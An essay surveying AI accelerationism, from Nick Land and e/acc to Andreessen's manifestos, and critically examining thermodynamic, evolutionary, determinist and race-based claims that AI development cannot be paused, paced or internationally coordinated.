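# Accelerationism and the claim that AI development cannot be coordinated

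## What accelerationists hold about AI and its governance

Accelerationism, in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), is the view that people should develop AI as fast as they can, and that attempts to slow or centrally direct the work are futile, harmful or both. Its best-known branch is effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack"). Okolo (2025), in *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, wrote that the idea had risen in Silicon Valley over the preceding three years and that its supporters set themselves against "doomers". Most people given that label are safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one, and who disagree about whether to halt AI development.

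Many accelerationists also claim that governments and companies could not agree to slow AI down even if they wanted to. This view is common well outside the movement. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) described it as common wisdom that it is "incredibly hard to coordinate to not build more dangerous AI", then asked what exactly the difficulty was. Wanting AI to develop quickly is a separate opinion from thinking it can't be restrained. People who dread fast AI may still expect every treaty to fail, and some may oppose a treaty because they think it would work.

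### From Nick Land to the White House

The term "accelerationism" came to AI from philosophy. Nick Land, an English philosopher born in 1962, taught at the University of Warwick until 1998 and co-founded a group there, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, that mixed theory with science fiction, cybernetics and rave music. Land saw capitalism as a process that drives itself. In his account, markets reward technology, which widens markets in turn, and this feedback speeds up until it reaches a singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses its makers. Human intentions play little part in this process, and Land thought it a mistake to put humans at the center of philosophy. He later moved to Shanghai and became a founding writer of the "Dark Enlightenment", a reactionary movement hostile to democracy. He objected to democratic politics partly because he thought it delays the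 acceleration.

In 2013 the theorists Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism, which would speed up technology to get past capitalism. In *Technological Accelerationism Is Not the Answer to Capitalism's Future*, the Chinese scholar Lu Zhoulai (2026) argues that the American right hijacked the idea from about 2018, made it a program for finding capital new outlets, and eventually fused it with the power of the US state. The dating is too neat, since Land had been writing about capitalism's self-acceleration in the 1990s. But Lu is right that the pro-market version now has the money and influence.

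E/acc began almost as a joke. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced the new ideology as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the baffled reaction, including that of Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, who called its creators "absolutely bonkers". Four pseudonymous writers, including Jezos and one who posts as bayeslord, set out the ideas in newsletters that year. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos said in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an audio discussion in which bayeslord described the alternative to acceleration as giving control to "a few hall monitors". In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon,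 a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded a hardware company, Extropic.

The "pmarca" in that title is the Twitter handle of Marc Andreessen, who helped create the first popular web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. Andreessen gave the position its widest audience through two essays. *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) appeared in June, less than three months after an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. It called the fear of AI a moral panic, compared those who hold it to an apocalypse cult, and urged the West to drive AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published in October, is the plainest written link between the philosopher, the online movement and the investors. It defined accelerationism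 as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, and named Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints".

Government policy moved the same way within two years. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and in July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*. The public argument in spring 2023 had been about whether to pause, but official policy now assumed a race and aimed to win it. By June 2026, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, there were two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and the US government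 was resisting state laws and leaving regulation to Congress.

It is unclear how far this was a victory for accelerationism as a doctrine. The Action Plan's case rests on national rivalry, and it does not mention Land or the fate of intelligence in the universe. The movement has also shrunk since then. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that it was mostly dead because AI had become too ordinary to build an identity around. A commenter replied that e/acc had faded because it got the unregulated technology sector it wanted. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht found that accelerationists in Washington were losing ground fifteen months after the inauguration, and that their well-funded political committees were provoking the defiance they were meant to deter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing the most advanced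 AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). So even if the movement is fading, its argument that AI development cannot be coordinated now applies to a current proposal.

### Markets, many AIs and open release

The first of e/acc's three preferences on governance is for markets over central control. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written by the movement's founders, starts from the idea in physics that the universe favors whatever captures and uses more energy, but its case against regulators rests mostly on three other arguments. One uses a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which the founders interpret to mean that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it. They infer that a civilization that permits many different experiments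 adapts faster, and that regulation slows adaptation by narrowing the range of experiments. They also argue that officials work from simple models of cause and effect, while an economy is chaotic and nobody sees more than part of it, so control of the whole is "practically impossible". In their view, even total surveillance would not help, because any model simple enough for people to understand would still leave out too much. Finally, they argue that hierarchies are fragile because corruption at the top spreads and information degrades on its way up.

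Andreessen draws the same conclusion from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among buyers and sellers and never reaches a planner. This is a serious argument against planning an economy, but less clearly one against limiting AI. A government that caps the number of chips in a training run needs to count chips, but it doesn't need to know what AI is for or where the economy is going. The appeal to Fisher also has a gap. Selection improves a population by eliminating the variants that fail, which works only as long as no single failure can destroy the whole population. Safety researchers worry that a failure of AI could do that.

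The second preference, for many competing AIs over one, follows from the first. Adherents expect rival systems to check one another and customers to abandon the ones that behave badly. They fear a single approved system because whoever controlled it would control everyone else.

Third, they prefer open release to licensing. Open release means publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can run or alter it. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission first. Andreessen objects to licensing by analogy with Prohibition, when sincere "Baptists" campaigned for the ban on alcohol and "bootleggers" got rich from it. In AI, he argues, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are the firms that want rules their competitors cannot afford to meet. He says the bootleggers usually win, which leads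 to regulatory capture, where firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. His example is the US banking reform of 2010, which was promoted as a fix for banks that were "too big to fail" but was followed by those banks growing larger. Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz adds a national argument. *Ben Horowitz* (a16z, 2026) presents his case that the Biden administration's preference for closed models let Chinese developers capture open-source AI, and that American companies and universities now run DeepSeek's models.

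The bootlegger test also applies to accelerationists. A venture capital firm with stakes in AI companies benefits from a lack of rules about as directly as an incumbent benefits from having them, and Andreessen closes his first essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" the engineers who build AI. His financial interest is no reason to think him wrong, but it does mean that motives will not settle the question for either side.

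Accelerationists can still support some laws on AI. Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals and hostile governments, and he proposes enforcing existing laws against hacking, theft and bioweapons, banning new harmful uses as they appear, and using AI for defense. This approach depends on there being a human culprit, so it offers no remedy for an AI system that escapes everyone's control. Andreessen sees no need for one because he believes that AI "doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than a toaster will, a belief on which much of his position on governance depends.

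### Where accelerationists disagree

The deepest disagreement is over whether humans should remain the dominant form of intelligence. E/acc's founders write that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists who expect consciousness to reach the stars in non-biological form. Andreessen holds nearly the opposite view. In the manifesto he writes, "All the machines work for us," and calls the techno-capital machine perhaps the most pro-human thing there is. Both camps can oppose regulation, but different evidence would change their minds. Proof that advanced AI was likely to push humanity aside would give Andreessen a reason to reconsider, while a thoroughgoing post-humanist might see it as progress toward the intended outcome.

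Accelerationists also disagree about whether anyone can steer AI development. Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, which a16z posted in April 2026. Buterin's alternative is called d/acc, with the "d" standing chiefly for "defensive". a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarizes it as accelerating more carefully to avoid both a concentration of power and a loss of control. d/acc is still a form of accelerationism, but it accepts that some directions are worse than others and that people can choose between them.

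Other accelerationists have softened on speed itself. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, offered the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht, who is looking for what he calls a better AI accelerationism, thinks the movement must moderate or lose to anti-AI populism. Accelerationists also disagree about the role of the state. Verdon's circle distrusts the state on principle, whereas Andreessen wants America and its allies to be strong. His conversation with Navin Girishankar of a Washington think tank (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) covers industrial policy, defense technology and the regulations he blames for holding AI back.

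### People who use only the race argument

Many people who don't share the accelerationist philosophy also say that AI cannot slow down, because if we hold back, someone less careful or less free will develop advanced AI first. Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories all make this argument, but not all of them are accelerationists. You can usually distinguish the two groups by asking whether they would slow down if they could verify that their rivals had. Accelerationists say no, while people who rely only on the race argument have to say yes, because their rivals were their only reason to hurry.

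Amodei's position is hard to classify. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage from the end of November 2026 in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. The first is the race argument, and an accelerationist would readily agree with the second. But Amodei also wants the frontier to move more slowly, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which no e/acc accelerationist would say.

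Some critics who are not keen on speed also think a slowdown is politically hopeless. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* makes this kind of argument. It rates the premises behind the fear of superintelligence anywhere from "pretty likely" to "very unlikely", sets them aside, and attacks only the plan to slow research by regulating companies, which it says "cannot possibly work".

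### Coordination, a pause and pacing

Coordination here means that two or more developers or states each limit their AI development on the understanding that the others do so too. A pause is a halt to the development of more capable systems, for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, for example through waiting periods or limits on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. A laboratory can pace without coordinating, for example by deciding on its own to wait two months before training its next model.

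In practice, people do not always distinguish voluntary slowdowns from international coordination. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI hoping for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry has shared safety standards, and asking governments to make international coordination a top priority. A voluntary slowdown can start with just one willing company, but international coordination requires states.

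Pacing is the vaguest of the three terms. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) regards a pause as a likely blunder, because work might resume later from a worse position. He prefers pacing, by which he means going faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they cannot, but concedes that "no one knows what that means" in practice. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the most concrete answer so far. Larsen and Dean would have companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an outside auditor check this, and move some compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their worked example, that research falls from 64 percent of a company's compute to 19 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence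 explosion (a runaway phase in which AI rapidly improves AI) by a year. They do not think a year is enough, and want to use it to build something more durable.

The claim that AI development cannot be coordinated depends a good deal on how much coordination is proposed. Showing that a worldwide halt lasting decades is hopeless tells us very little about whether an audited cap on a handful of American companies could work.

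### Four versions of the claim

The claim that AI development cannot be coordinated can mean at least four things. Each has a short name below, with a sentence a believer might say.

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | "AI is mathematics and code, and no treaty can stop people from doing mathematics." |
| Infeasible with today's actors | "A treaty could work on paper, but Washington, Beijing and the companies will never sign one in time." |
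| Harmful when one-sided | "If we slow down and our rivals don't, they get the technology first." |
| Possible but undesirable | "Every country could sign the treaty and keep it, and people would die waiting for the cures." |

Andreessen comes nearest to claiming that AI development cannot be coordinated when he writes that AI is "like air" and "will be everywhere". But he adds that stopping it would take a world government that monitors every computer, and that "we would not have a society left to protect" afterward. This objection fits the view that coordination is possible but undesirable at least as well as the view that it is impossible. So does the manifesto's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths.

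Ferguson's observation that there is little sign of an arms control agreement supports only the claim about today's actors. It describes 2026, and an election or a bad enough accident could make it out of date. Grace doubts the same claim. She points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, which makes it odd to think they could not resolve the standoff. Andreessen and Amodei, with China in mind, both warn against one-sided restraint. That warning is even narrower, since it applies to going first or going alone and doesn't apply to a deal that both sides keep.

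These versions are separate claims, so an answer to one may not answer the others. Suppose engineers prove that nobody can hide a large training run, because its electricity use and heat reveal it, and inspectors find every such run in trials. For AI that needs such runs, this would remove the best support for the claim that coordination is impossible in principle. But governments may still refuse to let inspectors in, so the claim about today's actors would not be refuted. A country that slows down before its rival admits inspectors could still fall behind. People who think a pause would lead to deaths would have more reason to object, since a pause could now happen.

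The exchange between Amodei and Lifland runs into the same difficulty. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the course of AI, want to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. This plan responds to the objection that a slowdown is "infeasible". If the talks failed because China was determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could "without losing to China", so they accept the warning about one-sided restraint almost in full. Amodei also argues that the benefits of AI are too great to put off. Lifland replies that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Even if China agreed to a slowdown, people would still disagree about whether that concern outweighs the benefits.

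## The argument that progress cannot be stopped

The boldest argument against coordination is that nobody controls technological progress, so nobody can agree to slow it. Verdon and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022) tries to ground this in physics. It claims that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more of the energy flowing through it. In this account, life is matter that became good at doing so, and evolution is a special case of the process. Intelligence is a faster version, because an animal that notices a pattern can exploit it without waiting for its descendants to evolve. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that moves resources toward the more useful companies and states. Verdon and bayeslord argue that a system that holds itself back will eventually lose to one that keeps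 adapting.

Many people reject the physics and still believe the last sentence. But without the physics, the founders could not claim that the universe is on their side.

### What the physics implies

The first step comes from Jeremy England, who proposed "dissipative adaptation" while he was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. England built on a relation that Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Imagine filming a tiny system, say a molecule in warm water, while an outside force pushes it around. The Crooks relation gives the odds of seeing that film compared with seeing the same film run backward:

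P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the system releases into the water, T is the water's temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. In the backward film, the outside force must also run in reverse. If the system releases no heat, both films are equally likely. If it releases ten times kT, the forward film is about 22,000 times likelier. Changes that release a lot of heat, such as burning wood, are therefore very hard to undo.

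The relation compares a process with its own reversal, whereas the e/acc argument needs a comparison between two different futures. England got closer to that by rearranging the relation to compare two states, j and k, that a system might reach from the same starting point:

P(j) / P(k) = exp(−(Eⱼ − Eₖ) / kT) × R(j) / R(k) × ⟨exp(−W / kT)⟩ₖ / ⟨exp(−W / kT)⟩ⱼ

The first factor favors the state with less energy, E. In the second, R is the chance of returning from a state to the start when the force runs in reverse, which measures how accessible the state is. In the third, W is the work the force does on the system along the way, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the routes to that state. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) interprets this to mean that if two states have similar energy and are similarly accessible, the more likely one is the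 one whose history shows "a more reliable dissipation of work".

Verdon and bayeslord turn this into the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it into entropy. This drops both conditions, and the accessibility condition matters a great deal. If a state is hard enough to reach, the energy it would use once it existed does not help it come about. Mars, for example, has received sunlight for as long as Earth has, but it has no known life.

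England's result also concerns how a state arose, so it may not help predict what that state will do next. He warned that dissipation need not keep rising over time, using an example much like a wine glass that absorbs a lot of energy as it resonates with a loud note, then shatters and absorbs very little. Close to equilibrium, his principle reduces to an older result in which a system settles where it produces the *least* entropy. He called the idea a speculative hypothesis that people would have to test in particular systems, and the systems tested so far are small. In one of the clearest cases, 40 metal beads in oil under a high voltage gathered into branching trees, which dissipated energy faster than the scattered beads had.

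*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016) models a hopping particle and a population of two kinds of self-replicators, both far simpler than a bacterium, let alone a civilization. It describes only "a possible analogy" to the way living things adapt. The founders of e/acc treated that analogy as a derivation.

Even if the physics did scale up, it would still rank futures by how much work they dissipate, and intelligence is only one way of doing that. A forest fire releases energy much faster than the trees did when they were alive, and so would a nuclear war. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*) that by the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically". Neither equation has a term for whether a future is better, or for whether the next AI model is trained in January or June.

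### Natural selection and markets

Evolution doesn't depend on England's hypothesis. It happens wherever things copy themselves with inherited differences that affect how many copies they leave. But it doesn't generally favor intelligence. Bacteria thrive without brains, and many parasites have lost organs their ancestors had. Verdon and bayeslord nevertheless expect higher intelligence to be "naturally statistically favored". They also say that nobody need fear a future of unconscious "zombie" machines because conscious ones would outcompete them, but they give no reason for this. If consciousness takes energy and doesn't improve performance, the unconscious machines should have the advantage.

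They use Fisher's theorem, which they also use against regulation, to extend their argument from biology to economics. They apply it to any variance in fitness, but Fisher's claim covered only the *additive genetic* variance, the part that comes from the separate average effects of genes, which parents pass on predictably. He held that natural selection, by changing how common different genes are, raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to this variance. Additive genetic variance excludes luck, upbringing and effects that depend on rare combinations of genes.

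An example shows why the adjective matters. Half of a population of clones leave one offspring each and half leave three, so the mean is two and the variance is one. If the difference is fully inherited, three-quarters of the next generation belong to the fertile type, and the mean rises to 2.5. The increase of 0.5 equals the variance divided by the mean, which is the form the theorem takes when generations don't overlap. Now suppose the parents with three offspring happened to live on better soil. The variance is the same, but the next generation does no better than the last.

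The theorem also covers only the change in mean fitness due to selection. A worsening environment, including rivals that have improved, can outweigh this change, so a population's mean fitness may fall even when the theorem holds.

A version of this holds for an industry. If each company's market share grows in proportion to its lead in efficiency over the industry average, and each company's own efficiency stays constant, average efficiency rises in proportion to the variance in efficiency among companies. The founders therefore have a point that an economy that permits many experiments gives competition more to work on, but it is weaker than it looks. Much business success is luck, which competitors cannot copy. "Fitness" here means winning market share, which a company can do by dumping its waste in a river. Selection also reduces the variance it depends on. In the example of the clones,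 improvement stops as the less fertile type disappears. An unregulated industry can similarly end in a monopoly, so a law is sometimes needed to preserve variety.

Verdon still relies on the argument. In a 2026 interview, Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold, told him that safety researchers would probably answer that they would accept as much variance as possible, provided that somebody reduced the risk of the worst outcomes for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because breakthroughs are extreme events too, and suppressing variance would eliminate them along with the disasters. This is false as a general rule. Drug trials keep some poisons off the market without stopping every cure, although they do delay cures, and limited liability caps an investor's losses without capping the gains. Whether anyone could do the same for AI depends on the specifics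 of AI, so a theorem about variance can't settle it.

The last step, that a system which restrains itself loses, holds only if a rival does not restrain itself. Hsu described a world divided in two, with AI slowed in one half and unrestricted in the other, and he and Verdon both expected the unrestricted half to dominate. They may be right, but selection works on populations, and if both halves adopted the same limit, there would be no faster half to take over. Hsu recognized this and said that the safety researchers' solution must therefore be world government. Verdon thought that the United States and China would go on building in secret even if they signed a deal to pause. Both are claims about politics and cheating, and neither depends on thermodynamics.

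### Whether a favored future is a good one

Verdon and bayeslord write that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of the universe". Even if the universe tended toward some future, that would not be a reason to want it. Thermodynamics favors the rusting of steel, for example, but people paint steel bridges to prevent it.

Verdon's answer to this is more careful than the slogan suggests. On Manifold he argued that pleasure and pain are only an animal's rough, biased estimate of whether it will survive, and that it makes more sense to value survival directly. He would measure a civilization by the free energy it captures and uses, much as the Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by their energy consumption. He considers this measure objective, unlike suffering, and compared critics who find it too inhuman to those who attacked Galileo for denying that the Earth was at the center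 of the universe.

The comparison fails because Galileo was making a claim about where the Earth is, not about what is good. Physicists can measure captured energy objectively, but they can do the same for mass, and nobody thinks a heavier civilization is a better one. Verdon could reply that creatures with no interest in persisting tend to disappear, so the values that last will be those that favor persistence. That would be a reason to expect such values to be common in the distant future, but not a reason for anyone alive today to adopt them, particularly if the creatures that persist are not human.

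The founders took the idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence from Nick Land. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), Land believes that digital superintelligence will kill everyone, and some of his San Francisco followers ask whether to hasten it. Verdon predicts that a similar process will lead to longer lives and symbiosis between people and machines. The two men agree fairly closely on what competition selects for, so something else must explain why their forecasts differ so much.

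### The same argument without physics

The secular version is more persuasive. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that civilization will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way. The three run Mechanize, a startup whose goal is to automate all work.

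Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886 without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each had a jet engine running in the spring of 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones; Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that independent discoveries of the same thing were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. Barnett and his co-founders add that separate civilizations converged too. When Cortés reached Mexico, he found cities on grids, irrigated fields, tax officials and a standing army, though its people had been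 isolated from Europe for more than 10,000 years.

The other half of the argument is that nations that refuse a powerful technology fall behind. Barnett and his co-founders accept that societies can do without a technology when a decent substitute exists, and they explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States this way. They also accept that the world has so far held back from human cloning, but think cloning would take decades or centuries to bring benefits. They claim that nobody can prevent a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They think AI fits this description better than any earlier technology because a machine could in principle do any task.

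Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had fallen ill, Americans would still have had telephones. This suggests that one laboratory could not stop AI by closing. It is weaker evidence about what a whole society could stop, because in all of these cases the societies wanted the invention and left people free to pursue it. No treaty restricted Hall and Héroult's work on aluminum, for example. The sample is also incomplete, because historians can list the inventions that several people made but not those that people could have made and never did.

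In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, tries to supply counterexamples to the claim that progress cannot be stopped. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who is saved and who is damned. Drago points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts. Some historians blame the lack of draft animals, but Drago replies that a person can push a wheelbarrow. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for almost two thousand years.

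A determinist can answer that carts reached Mexico eventually, and that everyone has concrete now. Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable, because it lets the determinist dismiss any missing technology as unimportant and any late one as merely delayed. That is a little unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who do say in advance which technologies nobody can refuse. But he is right that their claim narrows over the essay. They start by saying that inventions emerge "almost spontaneously" once the prerequisites are there, but by the end they say that only those with a quick and overwhelming advantage are certain to come.

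### When it comes, and in what form

Barnett and his co-founders write of such a technology that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible," but that giving it up altogether seems beyond us. Given this concession, their argument does not apply to a pause or pacing, since neither requires anyone to give up AI forever.

They have their own example of how much time is at stake. Working from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and they offer the short gap as proof that invention follows quickly once the means exist. Although two years is negligible on the scale of civilizations, it matters a lot in AI policy. Larsen and Dean want their cap on research compute to gain just one year, and an argument that is accurate only to within a few decades cannot rule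 that out.

The date when the means become available is not fixed either. Drago lists decisions that made modern AI arrive sooner: Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, when it could have kept it private; donors who expected no return funded OpenAI in its early years; and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff, he says, did not expect it to succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, though this is a guess. Still, if people can choose to speed up a technology, they can probably choose to slow it down.

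MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* notes that household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago. Some kind of refrigerator would probably have reached every kitchen, but lobbying and marketing helped decide which kind.

Barnett and colleagues deny that there is any such choice with AI. They argue that giving a cleaner a better vacuum still leaves one human in every room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no humans, so full automation will outcompete tools that assist workers. Drago replies that people can create substitutes on purpose. Renewable energy could not compete with coal until governments had subsidized it for years. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that assists people. This approach is called differential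 technological development, which means speeding up the safer technology so that it arrives before or instead of the dangerous one. His example avoids the determinists' rule about substitutes because policy created the substitute. It is much less certain that AI that helps workers could compete with AI that replaces them, and Drago admits that it might do so only for a while.

Whether a country that refuses AI would fall behind depends on what it refuses. A country that banned AI from its hospitals, factories and army probably would decline. Its position would be different if it used existing AI everywhere and limited only the training of more powerful models, and different again if its rivals did the same. The essay warns about "any nation that chooses not to adopt AI", a choice almost nobody proposes.

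### "Meditations on Moloch"

One of the most influential accounts of runaway competition is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wanted to stop such competition. It describes what he called multipolar traps, in which one of several rivals finds that it can gain an edge by sacrificing something else that they all value. The others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Once everyone has, nobody is ahead, and the thing they valued is gone. An AI company that cuts its safety testing from three months to three weeks puts its competitors in this position. Alexander personified the process as Moloch, the Canaanite god of child sacrifice, a figure he took from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl".

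Alexander's picture of competition is close to Land's. Both think that unrestrained competition discards whatever doesn't help the competitors win, and that this will include human happiness. Land was willing to see humans go, but Alexander wanted to "kill God", by which he meant defeating Moloch and the other impersonal forces, including Gnon, Land's name for reality as it is regardless of what anyone wants. So two people can accept nearly everything in the e/acc description of the world and draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

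The essay also exposes a weakness in e/acc's optimism. Verdon says that capitalism turns self-interest into a sort of "emergent altruism", since people get rich by being useful to one another. This has been true for much of history because companies need human workers and customers. But Barnett and his co-founders expect AI to do all the work eventually. If they are right, companies will no longer need human workers, which removes one of the two reasons to expect competition to serve people.

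Alexander offers little support to advocates of a treaty, however. He considered whether an authoritarian society could isolate itself from these pressures, and concluded that it would probably lose to outside competitors. He hoped instead for a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that would protect human values and be powerful enough to end the competition permanently. This is close to the single all-powerful AI that Verdon fears most. It would also require someone to build superintelligence, and to get it right before a rival built something worse.

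As an argument about coordination, the essay supports the warning against one-sided restraint but doesn't show that a shared limit is impossible. Alexander's traps arise because some competitor is always free to defect. A limit that covers every serious competitor removes that freedom for the one activity it covers, and it doesn't require a ruler of the universe. The difficulty of getting everyone to join depends on how many competitors there are and how far they trust one another. Alexander may be pessimistic partly because he assumes that they are almost perfectly selfish.

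### Campaigning for the inevitable

Barnett and colleagues end their essay with a recruitment notice: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." If nobody can slow AI down, it is hard to see why it needs help or why anyone should campaign against slowing it. Drago compares them to Marx, who considered the revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start it, and to Calvin, who believed in predestination but kept preaching. He also suspects a practical motive, because very few people can push AI forward and a company that wants to hire them benefits if they think the work will happen with or without them.

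One decent reply is that full automation may be inevitable even though its date is not fixed. Barnett and his co-founders think it would bring medical cures to billions of people now alive, many of whom would die waiting if it came late, so they have good reason to hurry. This position is consistent, but it abandons the claim that nobody can slow AI, since hurrying to prevent a delay assumes that a delay is possible.

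Another reply is that an inevitable event can happen through people's efforts. A football team may be certain to beat a much weaker one, but only because its players will run and tackle as usual. Marx could have said that pamphlet writers were part of how history would produce the revolution. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it also means that the forecast depends on how many people keep working toward the event, and they may stop if someone persuades them to.

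Verdon's position is the hardest to pin down. In the Manifold interview he called progress "inevitable" and told listeners they don't have the power to stop it. Later in the same conversation he said that "the world is way more steerable than you think", and he credited his own movement with holding off the over-regulation of AI for now. Asked to imagine his opponents winning over the next ten years or so, he described a world government that bans rival AIs and rules through a single system of its own, like *1984* with better technology, and said it might last until an asteroid hit. Someone who fears this outcome cannot also believe that restraint is impossible in principle. Of the four versions of the claim, Verdon holds the one that says coordination is possible but undesirable, though he also invokes a law of nature as encouragement.

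He reconciles the two halves by separating the direction of history from the route. People can't stop progress, he says, but they can avoid harming themselves along the way. That is a reasonable view, but it leaves room for slowing AI by a year or two to make it safer, because every such proposal concerns the route.

Verdon's favorite argument against people who warn of disaster relies on "hyperstition", a term from Land's circle at Warwick for a belief that makes itself true. In 2023 he told Lex Fridman that the "doom mindset" was hyperstitious and that optimism likewise makes a better future more likely. By 2026 he had several examples. He argued that researchers who fear a terrible virus go looking for one, and it leaks from the laboratory. People who talk of unplugging machines and bombing data centers may teach future machines to treat humans as enemies. He also argued that early forecasters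 of AI catastrophe described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of AI laboratories saw a product worth building, then hired the forecasters' followers to build it.

The claim that warnings about AI are self-fulfilling has some truth in it. Fear of what AI might do, or of who else might build it, helped inspire the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But beliefs change the world only by changing what people do, and a frightening forecast can push people either way. A rumor that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making depositors withdraw their money, while a flood warning can prevent damage by leading a town to build a levee. Warnings about AI have led some people to found laboratories and others to draft safety laws, so anyone who calls the warnings self-fulfilling has to show that the first effect is larger. Verdon's advice to stop thinking about doom could also discourage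 people from taking precautions.

"Nobody can stop this" is a better candidate for a hyperstition, a belief that helps make itself true, than "this might kill us". It gives an engineer with doubts a reason to take the job and an official a reason not to open negotiations. MIT Technology Review notes that prophets of inevitability earn lecture fees and book contracts, while their audiences get the comfort of thinking that the future is already decided and might have an agreeable place for them. An accelerationist can fairly answer that a forecast may be both convenient and correct, and that if the economic pressure is as strong as it looks, talk of inevitability adds nothing to it. In that case, the talk should be easy to give up. If it does add something, then slowing AI seems impossible partly because people expect one another not to try, and it would seem less so if those expectations changed.

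## The race between developers as a game

The race argument assumes only that rival developers act in their own interest, and it doesn't depend on a law of nature. A developer that waits while the others carry on loses customers, staff and investors, so none of them waits, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to states in 2024 and wrote that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful to me". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes this remark and disputes it.

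Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when it follows that AI development cannot be coordinated. This depends on how much danger racing adds and how much the developers value each outcome.

### Same prizes, different games

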